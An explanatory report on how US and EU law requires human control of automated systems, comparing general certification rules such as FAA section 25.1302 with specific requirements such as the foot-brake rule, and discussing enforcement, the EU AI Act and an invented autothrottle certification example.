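# Requiring human control of automated systems: general certification rules, specific interface requirements and their enforcement

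## What it means to require human control, and who checks it

Laws in the United States and the European Union require the makers of aircraft, cars and some artificial intelligence (AI) software to design their products so that a person can stay in control of what is automated. Examples of such automation include an autopilot that holds altitude, a system that keeps a car in its lane and a program that ranks job applicants. AI law calls this control human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand what an automated system is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it in time.

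The rules take two forms. A general rule states the result a design must achieve and leaves the means to the manufacturer. A specific interface requirement names a control, display, alert or timing that the product must have. The choice between them largely determines how anyone can check the product.

### What the person has to be able to do

Control requires four abilities. The person must know what state the system is in, notice a fault, decide what to do about it, and act in time through a control that works. A person who lacks any one of them is not in control. A pilot may see and understand a fault, for example, but be unable to move the right control before the aircraft stalls.

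*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of interfaces for people who supervise AI systems, cites an earlier list of four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two largely overlap with the abilities above, but self-control and intentions are qualities of the person, and a rule about product design can do little for an overseer who is exhausted or does not care.

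### Why assigning a watcher often fails

The easiest way to meet a requirement for human control is to assign someone to monitor the system. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this tends to work poorly, drawing mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

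Taking over is hard because physical skills fade without use, especially judging how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. A former manual operator who has since only monitored the plant may be inexperienced again, and has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves mostly by running it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

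The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to intervene quickly in an automated plant lacks this picture and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does little to help, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and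 weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Her remedies depend on how quickly things go wrong:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- Where the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
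- For somewhat faster failures, responses that operators have practised over and over on a realistic simulator can buy time.
- For failures within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

An aircraft in the air is an awkward case, because nobody can shut it down and somebody or something has to stabilise it.

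*Ironies of Automation* is a brief paper that reasons from other people's studies and plant experience rather than from an experiment of its own. Its argument is strongest for systems that rarely fail. Bainbridge allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest spending on training. Still, researchers keep finding the same pattern in new settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists over-reliance, reduced awareness of the situation and loss of skill among the possible effects of AI-based automation on human decision makers.

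A law that only requires a person to monitor the system leaves all these problems in place. The law also has to cover what that person needs to do the job, such as the alarms, the displays, the controls and the time available.

### Two legal texts and the scale between them

Two rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of federal rules, show how differently a law can require human control. Section 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, is a general rule for airliners that has been in force since 2013. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks associated with the intended functions of the flight deck equipment. Among other things, the equipment must behave predictably and the pilots must be able to intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". The section does not prescribe a particular lever, colour,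 sound or number of seconds.

For cars, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* requires that the service brakes (the ones a driver uses to slow down and stop, not the parking brake) "shall be activated by means of a foot control." An inspector can check this by looking into the footwell, and a hand lever would fail even if it stopped the car in half the distance.

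Some rules fall between these two categories. The brake standard alone has requirements across most of the range between them, as the table shows.

| What the rule fixes | Example | What the manufacturer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the person | Trained pilots can safely perform their tasks (section 25.1302) | The displays, controls and alerts, and how to show that they work |
| A result for one component | The driver can read the brake warning in all day and night conditions (Standard 135) | The type of lamp and its brightness |
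| A measured limit | The car stops from 100 km/h within 70 metres (Standard 135) | The kind of brake, its size and its materials |
| A choice of features | Either a warning device or a visual check reveals worn brakes (Standard 135) | Which of the two to provide |
| A named feature | A foot control; on some cars, the words "STOP—BRAKE FAILURE" in capitals at least 6.4 mm high (Standard 135) | Very little |

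The measured limit in the middle deserves a closer look, because it leaves the engineering open and still gives a yes or no. A test driver makes six stops from 100 km/h, pressing the pedal with no more than 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg mass. The car passes if at least one stop is within 70 metres. Cars too slow for that test have to meet a formula:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here V is the test speed in km/h and S is the longest permitted stopping distance in metres. At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres, and at 80 km/h it gives 46.4 metres. The squared term corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared. One can read the linear term as an allowance of roughly a third of a second for the brakes to take effect.

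The standard measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the pedal, so the test excludes the time a driver needs to see the hazard and decide to brake. Of the four abilities, it covers only acting, and only the vehicle's part in that. The warning lamp helps the driver notice a fault in the brakes themselves, but the standard otherwise relies on the driver being alert.

Section 25.1302 is much broader and, at least on paper, covers all four abilities. But it assumes that pilots are already trained, and its requirement to help crews manage their errors does not cover errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand, the skill Bainbridge expected to fade. Other rules have to provide for training and practice.

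Specific requirements also cover some controls and not others, which can seem odd to outsiders. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces US car safety standards, confirmed to the Commercial Carrier Journal that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). Some requirements limit the driver's control. Standard 135, the brake standard, prohibits any switch that would let the driver disable antilock brakes, which automatically limit wheel slip under braking. A requirement for a named feature can also remain in force after the assumption behind it no longer holds. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed applying the brake standard differently to vehicles with and without manual driving controls.

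### Three ways of checking

In aviation, the regulator checks a product before anyone may sell it. Under US car law, the manufacturer vouches for its product and the regulator tests samples later. EU product law relies on assessment against published technical standards. Each method suits some kinds of rule better than others.

**Aircraft approval before sale.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes US aviation safety rules and approves aircraft designs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs in the EU. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the American process into seven phases. After the manufacturer applies, the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. At this stage, it can grant an exemption from a rule or write a special condition for a new feature that existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then drafts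 a plan for each regulation, describing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance. The FAA decides whether these methods, called the means of compliance, are technically sound.

Next the FAA audits the factory, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. Once it has verified that the design meets every requirement, it approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Mass production needs a separate production certificate. Under a practice called delegation, the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees make findings on its behalf.

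This arrangement makes a rule like section 25.1302 workable. "Appropriate to the task" means little by itself, but the manufacturer and the regulator can agree in advance on what evidence would show that a given display or control meets that standard. The drawback is that much depends on what the regulator learns about the design during those phases.

No agency approves a car before sale in the United States. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) explains that the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and that the law requires it to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. According to its *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, the agency buys new cars from dealers, so that it gets what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test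 them. An apparent failure starts an investigation, in which the manufacturer may examine the failed vehicle and question the laboratory's staff. If the manufacturer does not then recall the cars, the agency can hold a public hearing and make a final decision of noncompliance.

Such a system needs rules that different people would apply in the same way. The manufacturer has to know beforehand what counts as failure, and a laboratory that tests the car a year later has to get the same answer. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards*, Congress requires each car safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". A duty to make controls "appropriate to the task" would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

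Objective standards do not require manufacturers to prove compliance in one particular way, though. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own testing. A manufacturer can therefore certify a vehicle that a laboratory could not put through those procedures, and the basis for the certification may become clear only when NHTSA asks for it. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after the company had put the Cybercab, a driverless car without traditional human controls, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The agency wanted to find out, among other things, whether Tesla had treated some of the standards' requirements as inapplicable to the vehicle.

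**Assessing EU products and AI against standards.** The European Union's *Conformity assessment* explains that a manufacturer must assess its own product against the applicable rules during design and production and document the result. For some products, it must also bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated for this purpose. The page adds that EU framework legislation provides a range of procedures from which the legislator can select for each law.

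Much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations draft at the European Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to conform to the law. The Commission notes that the burden is then on authorities to prove that the product breaks the law. The EU can thus keep its statute general while standards supply the specifics, and a manufacturer may depart from a standard if it documents why its own solution satisfies the law.

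The EU AI Act works the same way. Under Article 43, as the European Commission published it before an amendment of July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems for uses such as hiring, education or credit assessment check their own systems, without a notified body. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications. AI in products already covered by their own EU safety law goes through the procedure for that product. The Commission has requested a standard on human oversight, but work on the AI standards has lagged behind the law. Danish Standards reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the EU postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, partly to give companies time to obtain the standards.

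All three methods can miss things, and in transport a separate body investigates what they missed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, says it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on roads, railways and water. It determines the probable cause and makes recommendations to regulators and companies. It can't compel anyone to follow them, but according to the FAA, recipients must reply formally and state what they are or are not doing and why. The FAA's replies are in a public database of recommendations that goes back to 1963.

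## Choosing between a general rule and a specific requirement

How a regulator checks a product narrows the choice of rule but does not determine it. The main theories of how to choose come from law and economics, and most of their examples concern pollution, buildings and food.

### Paying once or paying each time

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the choice depends heavily on cost. Specific requirements usually cost more to write, because the regulator has to settle the details in advance. General rules cost more to apply, because each company has to work out what the rule means for its own case, and an official then has to do the same when judging what the company did. (Kaplow called the two forms "rules" and "standards", which is confusing for anyone used to US car standards, many of which are quite specific.)

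Kaplow also argued that companies are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A designer who knows that a car needs a foot brake will include one, but may guess wrong about what an official will later consider "appropriate".

The choice depends heavily on how many similar cases arise. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government, explains that when the same situation keeps coming up, a regulator saves money by deciding once what the law requires. When cases are rare and differ from each other, most of the work of writing specific requirements in advance would go into situations that never arise.

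Suppose a specific requirement takes 10 units of effort to write and 0.5 to check on each design, while a general rule takes 2 to write and 3 to check. For n designs, the specific requirement takes 10 + 0.5n in total and the general rule takes 2 + 3n. The totals are equal when n = 8 / 2.5 = 3.2, so the specific requirement takes less effort for four or more designs.

| Designs | Specific requirement | General rule |
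|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 62 |

These totals assume that the specific requirement never needs revision. Suppose new technology forces a complete rewrite every five years, at 10 units each time, while the general rule can stay as it is. Over 20 years the regulator writes four versions, for 40 units. The specific requirement still takes fewer units in total if there is one new design a year (50, against 62 for the general rule), but more if there is one every two years (45 against 32). It saves 2.5 units of checking per design, so it takes four designs to offset a rewrite.

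Mistakes can matter much more than either of these costs. Kaplow's framework, as Decker describes it, assumes that the regulator would arrive at the same content whether it did the work early or late. In practice, one kind of rule may catch an unsafe design that the other misses. Suppose there are 20 designs and no rewrites, and an undetected unsafe design costs 100 units. If the specific requirement misses an unsafe design that an official applying the general rule would have caught, its total rises from 20 to 120, and the general rule has the lower total, at 62. If the official instead accepts a weak argument for an unsafe design that the specific requirement would have ruled out, the general rule's total rises from 62 to 162.

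The saving of 2.5 units per design disappears if the specific requirement is 2.5 percentage points more likely to let an unsafe design through. If the loss were 1,000 units, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point would cancel the saving. For hazards that can kill many people, the cost of writing and checking the rules should rarely decide the choice between them unless they are about equally good at catching unsafe designs.

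### Whether anyone can measure the result

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent much of his career on what he calls performance-based regulation, which includes both general rules and measured limits, such as the stopping distance for cars. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), which summarizes a workshop with officials and researchers, gives the example of plants growing beside a railway. A rule could require the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it could require a gap of at least three feet. Kaplow's argument about the cost of writing rules mainly concerns the choice between those two versions, while Coglianese's warnings apply to both.

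The workshop participants thought that performance rules work best when someone can measure the result. An instrument in a smokestack can record emissions continuously. Nobody can measure how a plant performs in a nuclear meltdown that has not happened, so the company has to predict it, usually with a model. Such models leave out many possible scenarios and depend on assumptions, for instance about how people will react to a fire alarm. Most evidence about human control is also predicted rather than measured, including Boeing's assumptions about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault.

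One participant worried that companies relying on predictions would fall into "legitimate self-delusion", presenting or interpreting their own data so that a design looks better than it would to a disinterested reviewer. This can happen without anyone lying. Fewer people are also able to challenge complicated models, and a regulator without the right experts may accept the company's analysis too readily.

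*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argued that such regulation can work poorly, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Coglianese's essay for The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives several examples. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides from its diesel cars for seven years, even though the limits were precise numbers. In a similar case, the Environmental Protection Agency had already sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines over emissions in 1998. It obtained an $83 million settlement, its largest at the time, according to *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash).

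A company can also comply in good faith and still cause harm if the regulator's tests are too narrow. American regulators first required medicine containers that children could not easily open. Many adults could not easily open them either and left them open afterwards, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed them put children and smaller adults at additional risk. In both cases, regulators later added tests for what they had missed. They could make the same mistake with a rule that people must be able to control a machine if the rule doesn't specify which people.

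### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure of a performance-based code happened in New Zealand. On 1 January 1993, the country replaced its detailed building requirements with a code that stated the results buildings had to achieve. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the code was meant to help the economy by making it easier for the building sector to innovate and become more efficient.

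The government also loosened the checking, as the political scientist Peter May describes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004). Local authorities approved buildings with little central oversight and had to accept compliance certificates from private certifiers. The law specified no inspections during construction. Builders could use new, cheaper methods, but neither the local authorities nor the certifiers could judge how those methods would perform, and they had little guidance. A developer could pick a lenient district and then choose between its local authority and a private certifier, which led to what May calls a race to the bottom.

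Buildings began to leak from the mid-1990s, especially those with a continuous, stucco-like outer skin. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) lists flat roofs, minimal eaves and poorly made flashings (the strips that keep water out of joints) among the causes. Another was a 1995 change to the technical standard for timber treatment, which allowed builders to use untreated pine. That change loosened a detailed standard, and it would probably have done damage under the old code too. Estimates of the total cost range from NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to NZ$23 billion for 89,000.

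The wording of the code was also at fault. The Hunn report, from an official inquiry, found that the code had no objective about providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. There were no approved methods for making a building weathertight. Builders also told the inquiry that good drainage and flashings would have added little to the cost of construction, so leaving them out saved little compared with the cost of repairs.

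Accounts differ on how much of this was due to the choice of a performance-based code. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based legislation and that many people see the case as a classic example of how not to write it. May disagreed, pointing out that similar cladding had caused trouble under more prescriptive codes in Vancouver and parts of the United States. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding method until Canada had updated its code. May concluded that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old code as well, but that someone would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. He blamed a government that wanted less regulation and did not want to pay for proper checking.

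This account seems more convincing, but the two comparisons can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the checking, because the places compared differed from New Zealand in many other ways. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities had weak feedback loops, and that insurance and lawsuits were limited in how well they could identify and price the main causes of the leaks. New Zealand replaced the failed system in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

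The case is relevant to aircraft and AI because their regulators also rely on others to do some of the checking, through delegation and notified bodies. May (2007) later warned in *Regulatory regimes and accountability* that gaps in accountability can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

### The arguments for each

The best argument for a general rule is that regulators cannot foresee every hazard. A manufacturer knows its own design better than any official, and a rule that sets the required result still applies when the manufacturer invents something new. A list of required features covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and it can rule out better designs, as the foot-brake requirement might.

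The most serious objection to general rules is that manufacturers can delude themselves. Self-delusion is hard to detect, and the manufacturer's knowledge, which was supposed to be the advantage, makes it worse. Defenders of general rules can reply that specific requirements also rest on guesses. Some participants in the 2002 workshop called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf", since nobody may have examined how much safety the required feature provides. That is a fair point, but general rules still need a regulator with enough expertise to recognize a bad analysis and reject it.

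The best argument for specific requirements is that everyone knows what they require. An inspector can find a violation without a theory of human behaviour, and a small company without specialists can comply. Decker also reports an argument from catastrophic risk. The threat of later punishment may not deter a company whose product could do more damage than the company is worth, so the law should prohibit the dangerous act beforehand. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead similarly suggest that mandating specific designs might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology works well.

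However, the argument from catastrophe only supports having someone check a dangerous product before people use it, which aviation regulators also do under general rules. The argument is stronger under US car law, which requires no official check before sale.

Another problem with specific requirements is that people can satisfy them without thinking about safety. Decker cites the official inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which concluded that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons" and that training put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. A general rule may not supply that understanding either. If neither the manufacturer nor the regulator has thought of a hazard, it probably won't appear in the evidence that a system meets the rule. But a general rule at least gives the regulator grounds to object if someone notices the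 hazard before approval.

### How much evidence there is

Hardly any research tests these arguments. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing performance rules with design requirements by asking the workshop participants and other colleagues, searching the academic literature and posting a request to an international mailing list. They found none. In a review finished in 2015, Decker still described the empirical work as limited and drew most of his conclusions from theory. In 2017 Coglianese called the reasons for preferring performance-based regulation "largely theoretical and conjectural."

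The available evidence is mostly case studies. They can show how a rule fails, but people tend to study disasters, so rules that work get less attention. Surveys of regulators are not much better as evidence. May cites one in which 60 percent of responding staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought a new risk-based approach to oversight would reduce safety margins, but their answers were predictions, and their own jobs were changing.

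No study appears to compare general rules with specific requirements for human control of automated systems, so any claim that one keeps pilots, drivers or AI overseers in control more reliably is based on analogy.

### A checklist for the choice

The theory and the cases suggest six questions to ask when drafting a rule. In the fourth question, "human factors evidence" means evidence about how people perceive, decide and act when they use equipment.

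| Question | Favours a specific requirement | Favours a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people understand the hazard? | Well, and a known feature controls it | Poorly, or it varies between designs |
| How many designs will the rule cover? | Many similar ones | Few, or very different ones |
| How fast do designs change? | Slowly | Fast enough to force frequent rewrites |
| Can the regulator judge human factors evidence? | No | Yes, well enough to reject it |
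| Can anyone measure the result before an accident? | No, only predict it | Yes, in realistic tests |
| How much does the manufacturer gain from a lenient reading? | A lot | Little |

The foot brake is an easy case for a specific requirement because the hazard is familiar, there are many car models, and foot braking has changed little in a century. For a new kind of cockpit display, the first three answers support a general rule, and the fourth may too if the regulator has its own specialists.

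The answers will often conflict. With a new form of automation, the hazard may be poorly understood and the design may change every few months, which favours a general rule. But if the regulator also cannot judge the evidence and nobody can measure the result, that favours a specific requirement. The last three questions should probably count for more here, because they determine whether an unsafe design is approved, and the example above suggests that preventing this matters more than avoiding a rewrite of the requirement. However, a specific requirement written without understanding the hazard may not keep out the unsafe design either. The regulator may have to hire experts, limit how people use the product or wait before approving it.

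The table makes the last question look more one-sided than it is. Decker notes that companies with a lot of money at stake look for ways to comply with the letter of specific rules while ignoring their purpose. Some studies he mentions attribute the failures of Enron and WorldCom to accountants who treated accounting rules this way. The same companies can also dispute the meaning of a general rule, so some of the literature Decker reviews concludes that neither form will work alone against them.

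### Using both

Most regulatory systems combine general rules with specific requirements. Passenger trains in the United States must have cars with sections that absorb part of the impact of a crash, and a separate performance requirement sets how much. The first requirement ensures that trains have a feature engineers know is useful, and the second prevents manufacturers from installing a token version. US rules for airliners similarly combine the general duty in section 25.1302 with detailed rules on crew alerts.

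Another method is an equivalency clause, which lets a company replace a required feature if it can show that its alternative performs comparably or better. Most companies still follow the simple requirement. The problem of evidence returns only for those that propose an alternative, because the regulator then has to make the difficult judgement of whether the alternative is equivalent.

A regulator can instead publish guidance on how to meet a general rule. This helps small companies most, but inspectors may come to treat the guidance as binding, and it then works much like the specific requirements it was meant to replace. Guidance also helps only if it is available when companies need it. New Zealand's law provided for officially accepted solutions, but there were no approved methods for weathertightness, so builders and certifiers had little more than a general goal to work from. The technical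 standards for the EU AI Act are late, which leaves a similar gap.

Regulators can also require companies to plan how they will manage risks to meet a public goal, an approach Coglianese and Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation*. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter and monitor them. This approach suits hazards that differ from plant to plant, but inspectors still have to act when a plan fails. May recounts that inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant beginning in January 2001. In the summer of 2002, ConAgra recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

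## Showing that a cockpit meets a general rule

Airliner cockpits are a good example of how a general rule works in practice, because the FAA published a compliance guide, the manufacturers' objections and its own reasons for section 25.1302 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The guide, advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, describes one acceptable way to comply. The equivalent European rule, CS 25.1302, has essentially the same requirements, and the FAA intended the means of compliance to be identical.

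### What each paragraph requires

Section 25.1302 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the aircraft. The manufacturer must consider each item both alone and in combination with the other flight deck equipment. The section's four lettered paragraphs set out the details.

Paragraph (a) requires equipment to provide the controls and information pilots need for every task its function involves. Cessna, which makes business jets, feared that this would require flight manuals to describe every feature of a flight management system, the computer that stores and follows the route. The FAA replied that the equipment, rather than the manual, should give pilots what they need.

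Paragraph (b) requires those controls and that information to be usable. Both must be clear and as precise as the task requires. Too much precision can be as bad as too little, because needless detail makes a display hard to read. Access must suit how urgently, how often and for how long pilots need something, so an urgent control should take fewer steps to reach than one they seldom use. If safety depends on pilots knowing how their actions have affected the aircraft, the equipment must make those effects apparent.

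Paragraph (c), on predictable behaviour and the ability to intervene, deals mainly with automation. The FAA takes predictable behaviour to mean that pilots can tell what a system is doing and why, without needing to know its software. For example, if an autopilot responds differently to the same button depending on the active mode, the design must make it unambiguous which response the pilot will get.

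Under paragraph (d), the equipment must help pilots manage their errors "to the extent practicable". The advisory circular describes four ways to do this:

- Let pilots detect an error or recover from it.
- Make the effects of the error evident, and make sure the aircraft can still land safely.
- Discourage the error with a switch guard or a request for confirmation.
- Block the effects of the error through the system's own logic.

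The circular is inconsistent about how many of these a design needs. In one passage, "one or more" is enough, while another lists all four joined by "and". The circular also warns against overdoing them, because a pilot who has to shut down an engine quickly cannot work through a series of guards and interlocks.

The older, specific requirements still apply. Cessna asked the FAA to exclude from the general rule any controls already covered by detailed rules on where a control sits and which way it moves. The FAA refused because a lever can satisfy those detailed rules and still lead pilots into error.

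### What the rule leaves out

Paragraph (d) excludes errors of manual flying skill, malicious acts, reckless acts and anything a pilot does under threat. It covers errors that result from a deliberate choice made in good faith. For example, if a pilot ignores a genuine alert because the system has given so many false ones, the designer has to deal with that error.

A less obvious gap is that the FAA reads paragraph (c) as excluding "automatic systems", which run with little or no human interaction. Its examples are digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which reduce side-to-side swinging of the aircraft's nose. Other rules apply to these systems, but pilots may have to give such a system a great deal of attention when it fails, as they did with the automatic nose-down trim of the 737 MAX.

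The section also excludes portable devices. If a pilot's tablet and the instrument panel show conflicting information, the conflict falls outside the rule.

The rule also does not require that pilots have anything to do. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA to favour designs that keep pilots actively involved in flying, arguing that they would understand the situation better and detect failures sooner. Bainbridge made a similar argument about operators who only monitor. The FAA declined to require active involvement for all systems because it could add a significant workload. It agreed that a design should let pilots understand the situation and notice failures in time, but pilots can stop looking at the information even when the cockpit provides everything they need.

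### How the rule came about

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The pilots and the autopilot had taken conflicting actions. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) treated the crash as an example of a problem not confined to any one manufacturer, airline or region.

The team behind that report included people from the FAA, NASA and the European aviation authorities and made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. The team found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it behaved, as the journalist David Learmount reported. Pilots also disagreed about which automatic modes to use in a given phase of flight, and whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations. According to FlightGlobal,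 one recommendation was to evaluate flight decks during certification for susceptibility to "design-induced error".

In a passage that Learmount quoted, the team acknowledged the economic pressure against safety changes that lack a strong link to an accident, and warned that more accidents could follow if nobody acted soon.

The rule took another 17 years. The FAA asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee to review how flight deck design contributes to pilot error, and the committee's human factors working group reported in June 2004. EASA adopted the resulting rule first (in 2006, according to the FAA). The FAA proposed its own version in February 2011 and published the final rule in May 2013.

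In its proposal, in the Federal Register (2011), the FAA admitted that regulators had sometimes accepted features known to contribute to pilot error, on the theory that training or procedures would make up for them. It now thought that this might be inappropriate. The existing rules also had gaps:

- One rule addressed the concentration and fatigue involved in using controls, but had no criteria for how to present information.
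- The rules on the direction in which controls move did not cover cursor devices, or controls inside on-screen menus.
- The rule on the minimum number of pilots considered workload, but its purpose was to decide how many pilots an aircraft needs.

The FAA found that manufacturers already met the European version of the new rule or intended to, so it expected no extra cost to them and no additional safety benefit. The gain would come from reducing the duplicated work of getting an aircraft approved in both the United States and Europe.

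Cessna and Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected. Cessna called the content of the rule "indeed good and valuable" but expected substantial one-off costs for human factors specialists and for documenting compliance. Garmin wrote that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule". The FAA answered that companies would have to pay these costs anyway to satisfy European regulators.

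That answer is fair, but it explains only why the second regulator to adopt a rule can do so cheaply. For anyone writing such a rule for the first time, Cessna's objection matters more than the FAA's estimate of zero cost. The FAA's analysis also gives no estimate of how many errors or accidents the rule would prevent.

### From a list of tasks to a plan

An applicant who follows the advisory circular starts by listing each system and feature that pilots interact with, along with its purpose and what pilots do with it. The descriptions have to be specific. The FAA will not accept that a display is meant to "enhance situation awareness" without further explanation, because displays can do that in very different ways. The applicant also has to state what it expects pilots to conclude and do when they see the information.

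It then judges each feature by three criteria:

- **Novelty** covers new technology, new procedures and new ways of interacting with a system, and also new uses of an old system that change the pilots' job.
- **Complexity** is complexity as the pilot experiences it, such as the number of items on a display or a knob with several modes.
- **Integration** is the extent to which systems depend on or affect each other in ways that matter to the pilots.

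A feature that rates highly on these criteria needs stronger evidence. A novel but simple feature will probably need less scrutiny than one that is both novel and complex.

Next, the applicant works out which rules apply to which features and proposes a means of compliance for each combination. It records these in a table and agrees on a certification plan with the FAA. The circular recommends involving the FAA as early as possible, so that the applicant does not spend money on a design that is later rejected.

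The circular offers five general means of compliance, and an applicant may combine them or propose others.

| Means | What the applicant does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Compares the system with one that the FAA has already approved | Two features approved on different aircraft may clash on the same flight deck |
| Design description | Supplies drawings, a description of the layout or the design philosophy | Often only background for other evidence |
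| Calculation or analysis | Works out, for example, whether pilots have a clear view through the windows | The FAA may ask for proof that the method is valid |
| Evaluation | Has people try a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, which need not match the final design | Depends on how realistic the equipment and tasks are |
| Test | Tries equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | Some conditions are hard to find or unsafe to create in flight |

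Analysis alone is not enough for a new way of managing displays, so the circular calls for simulation or flight tests of typical situations.

### An example: a new autothrottle mode

An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust automatically. Suppose that a manufacturer adds a mode for descents, which holds the engines at idle and is meant to start holding the selected speed again when the aircraft levels off. It does this only if the autopilot is also in its descent mode. If the pilots have switched the autopilot to another mode, the engines stay at idle after the aircraft levels off and the speed falls. (The design and the numbers below are invented.)

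The pilots' tasks include selecting the mode, checking that it is active, monitoring the speed, noticing any change of mode and taking over the thrust by hand. The button is a familiar kind, but the mode is new and its behaviour depends on another system. The applicant might therefore propose the following evidence.

| What pilots must be able to do | Paragraph | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find and press the button | (a), (b) | Statement of similarity to an approved panel |
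| Read the name of the active mode in bright sunlight | (b) | Bench test under the brightest expected light |
| Notice whether the mode has changed at level-off | (b), (c) | Simulator test |
| Take over the thrust by hand | (c) | Simulator test, confirmed in flight |
| Recover after selecting the wrong mode | (d) | Simulator test that begins with the wrong mode active |

For the third row, the company writes a scenario in which air traffic control changes the assigned altitude late in the descent. The pilots switch the autopilot to another mode to comply, and the aircraft levels off with its engines at idle. The selected speed is 145 knots, and the company and the FAA have agreed that the aircraft must not slow below 130 knots.

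If the aircraft loses 1.5 knots a second, it reaches 130 knots after 15 / 1.5 = 10 seconds. Suppose the engines need 5 seconds to build up thrust from idle, and the speed keeps falling at the same rate until they do. The pilots then have 5 seconds to notice the problem and push the levers forward.

Eight crews fly the scenario. Seven react within 5 seconds, but the eighth takes 9 seconds. The airplane's speed falls for 14 seconds in all, to 145 − (1.5 × 14) = 124 knots. The design fails, because the company and the FAA had agreed on a minimum of 130 knots for every crew.

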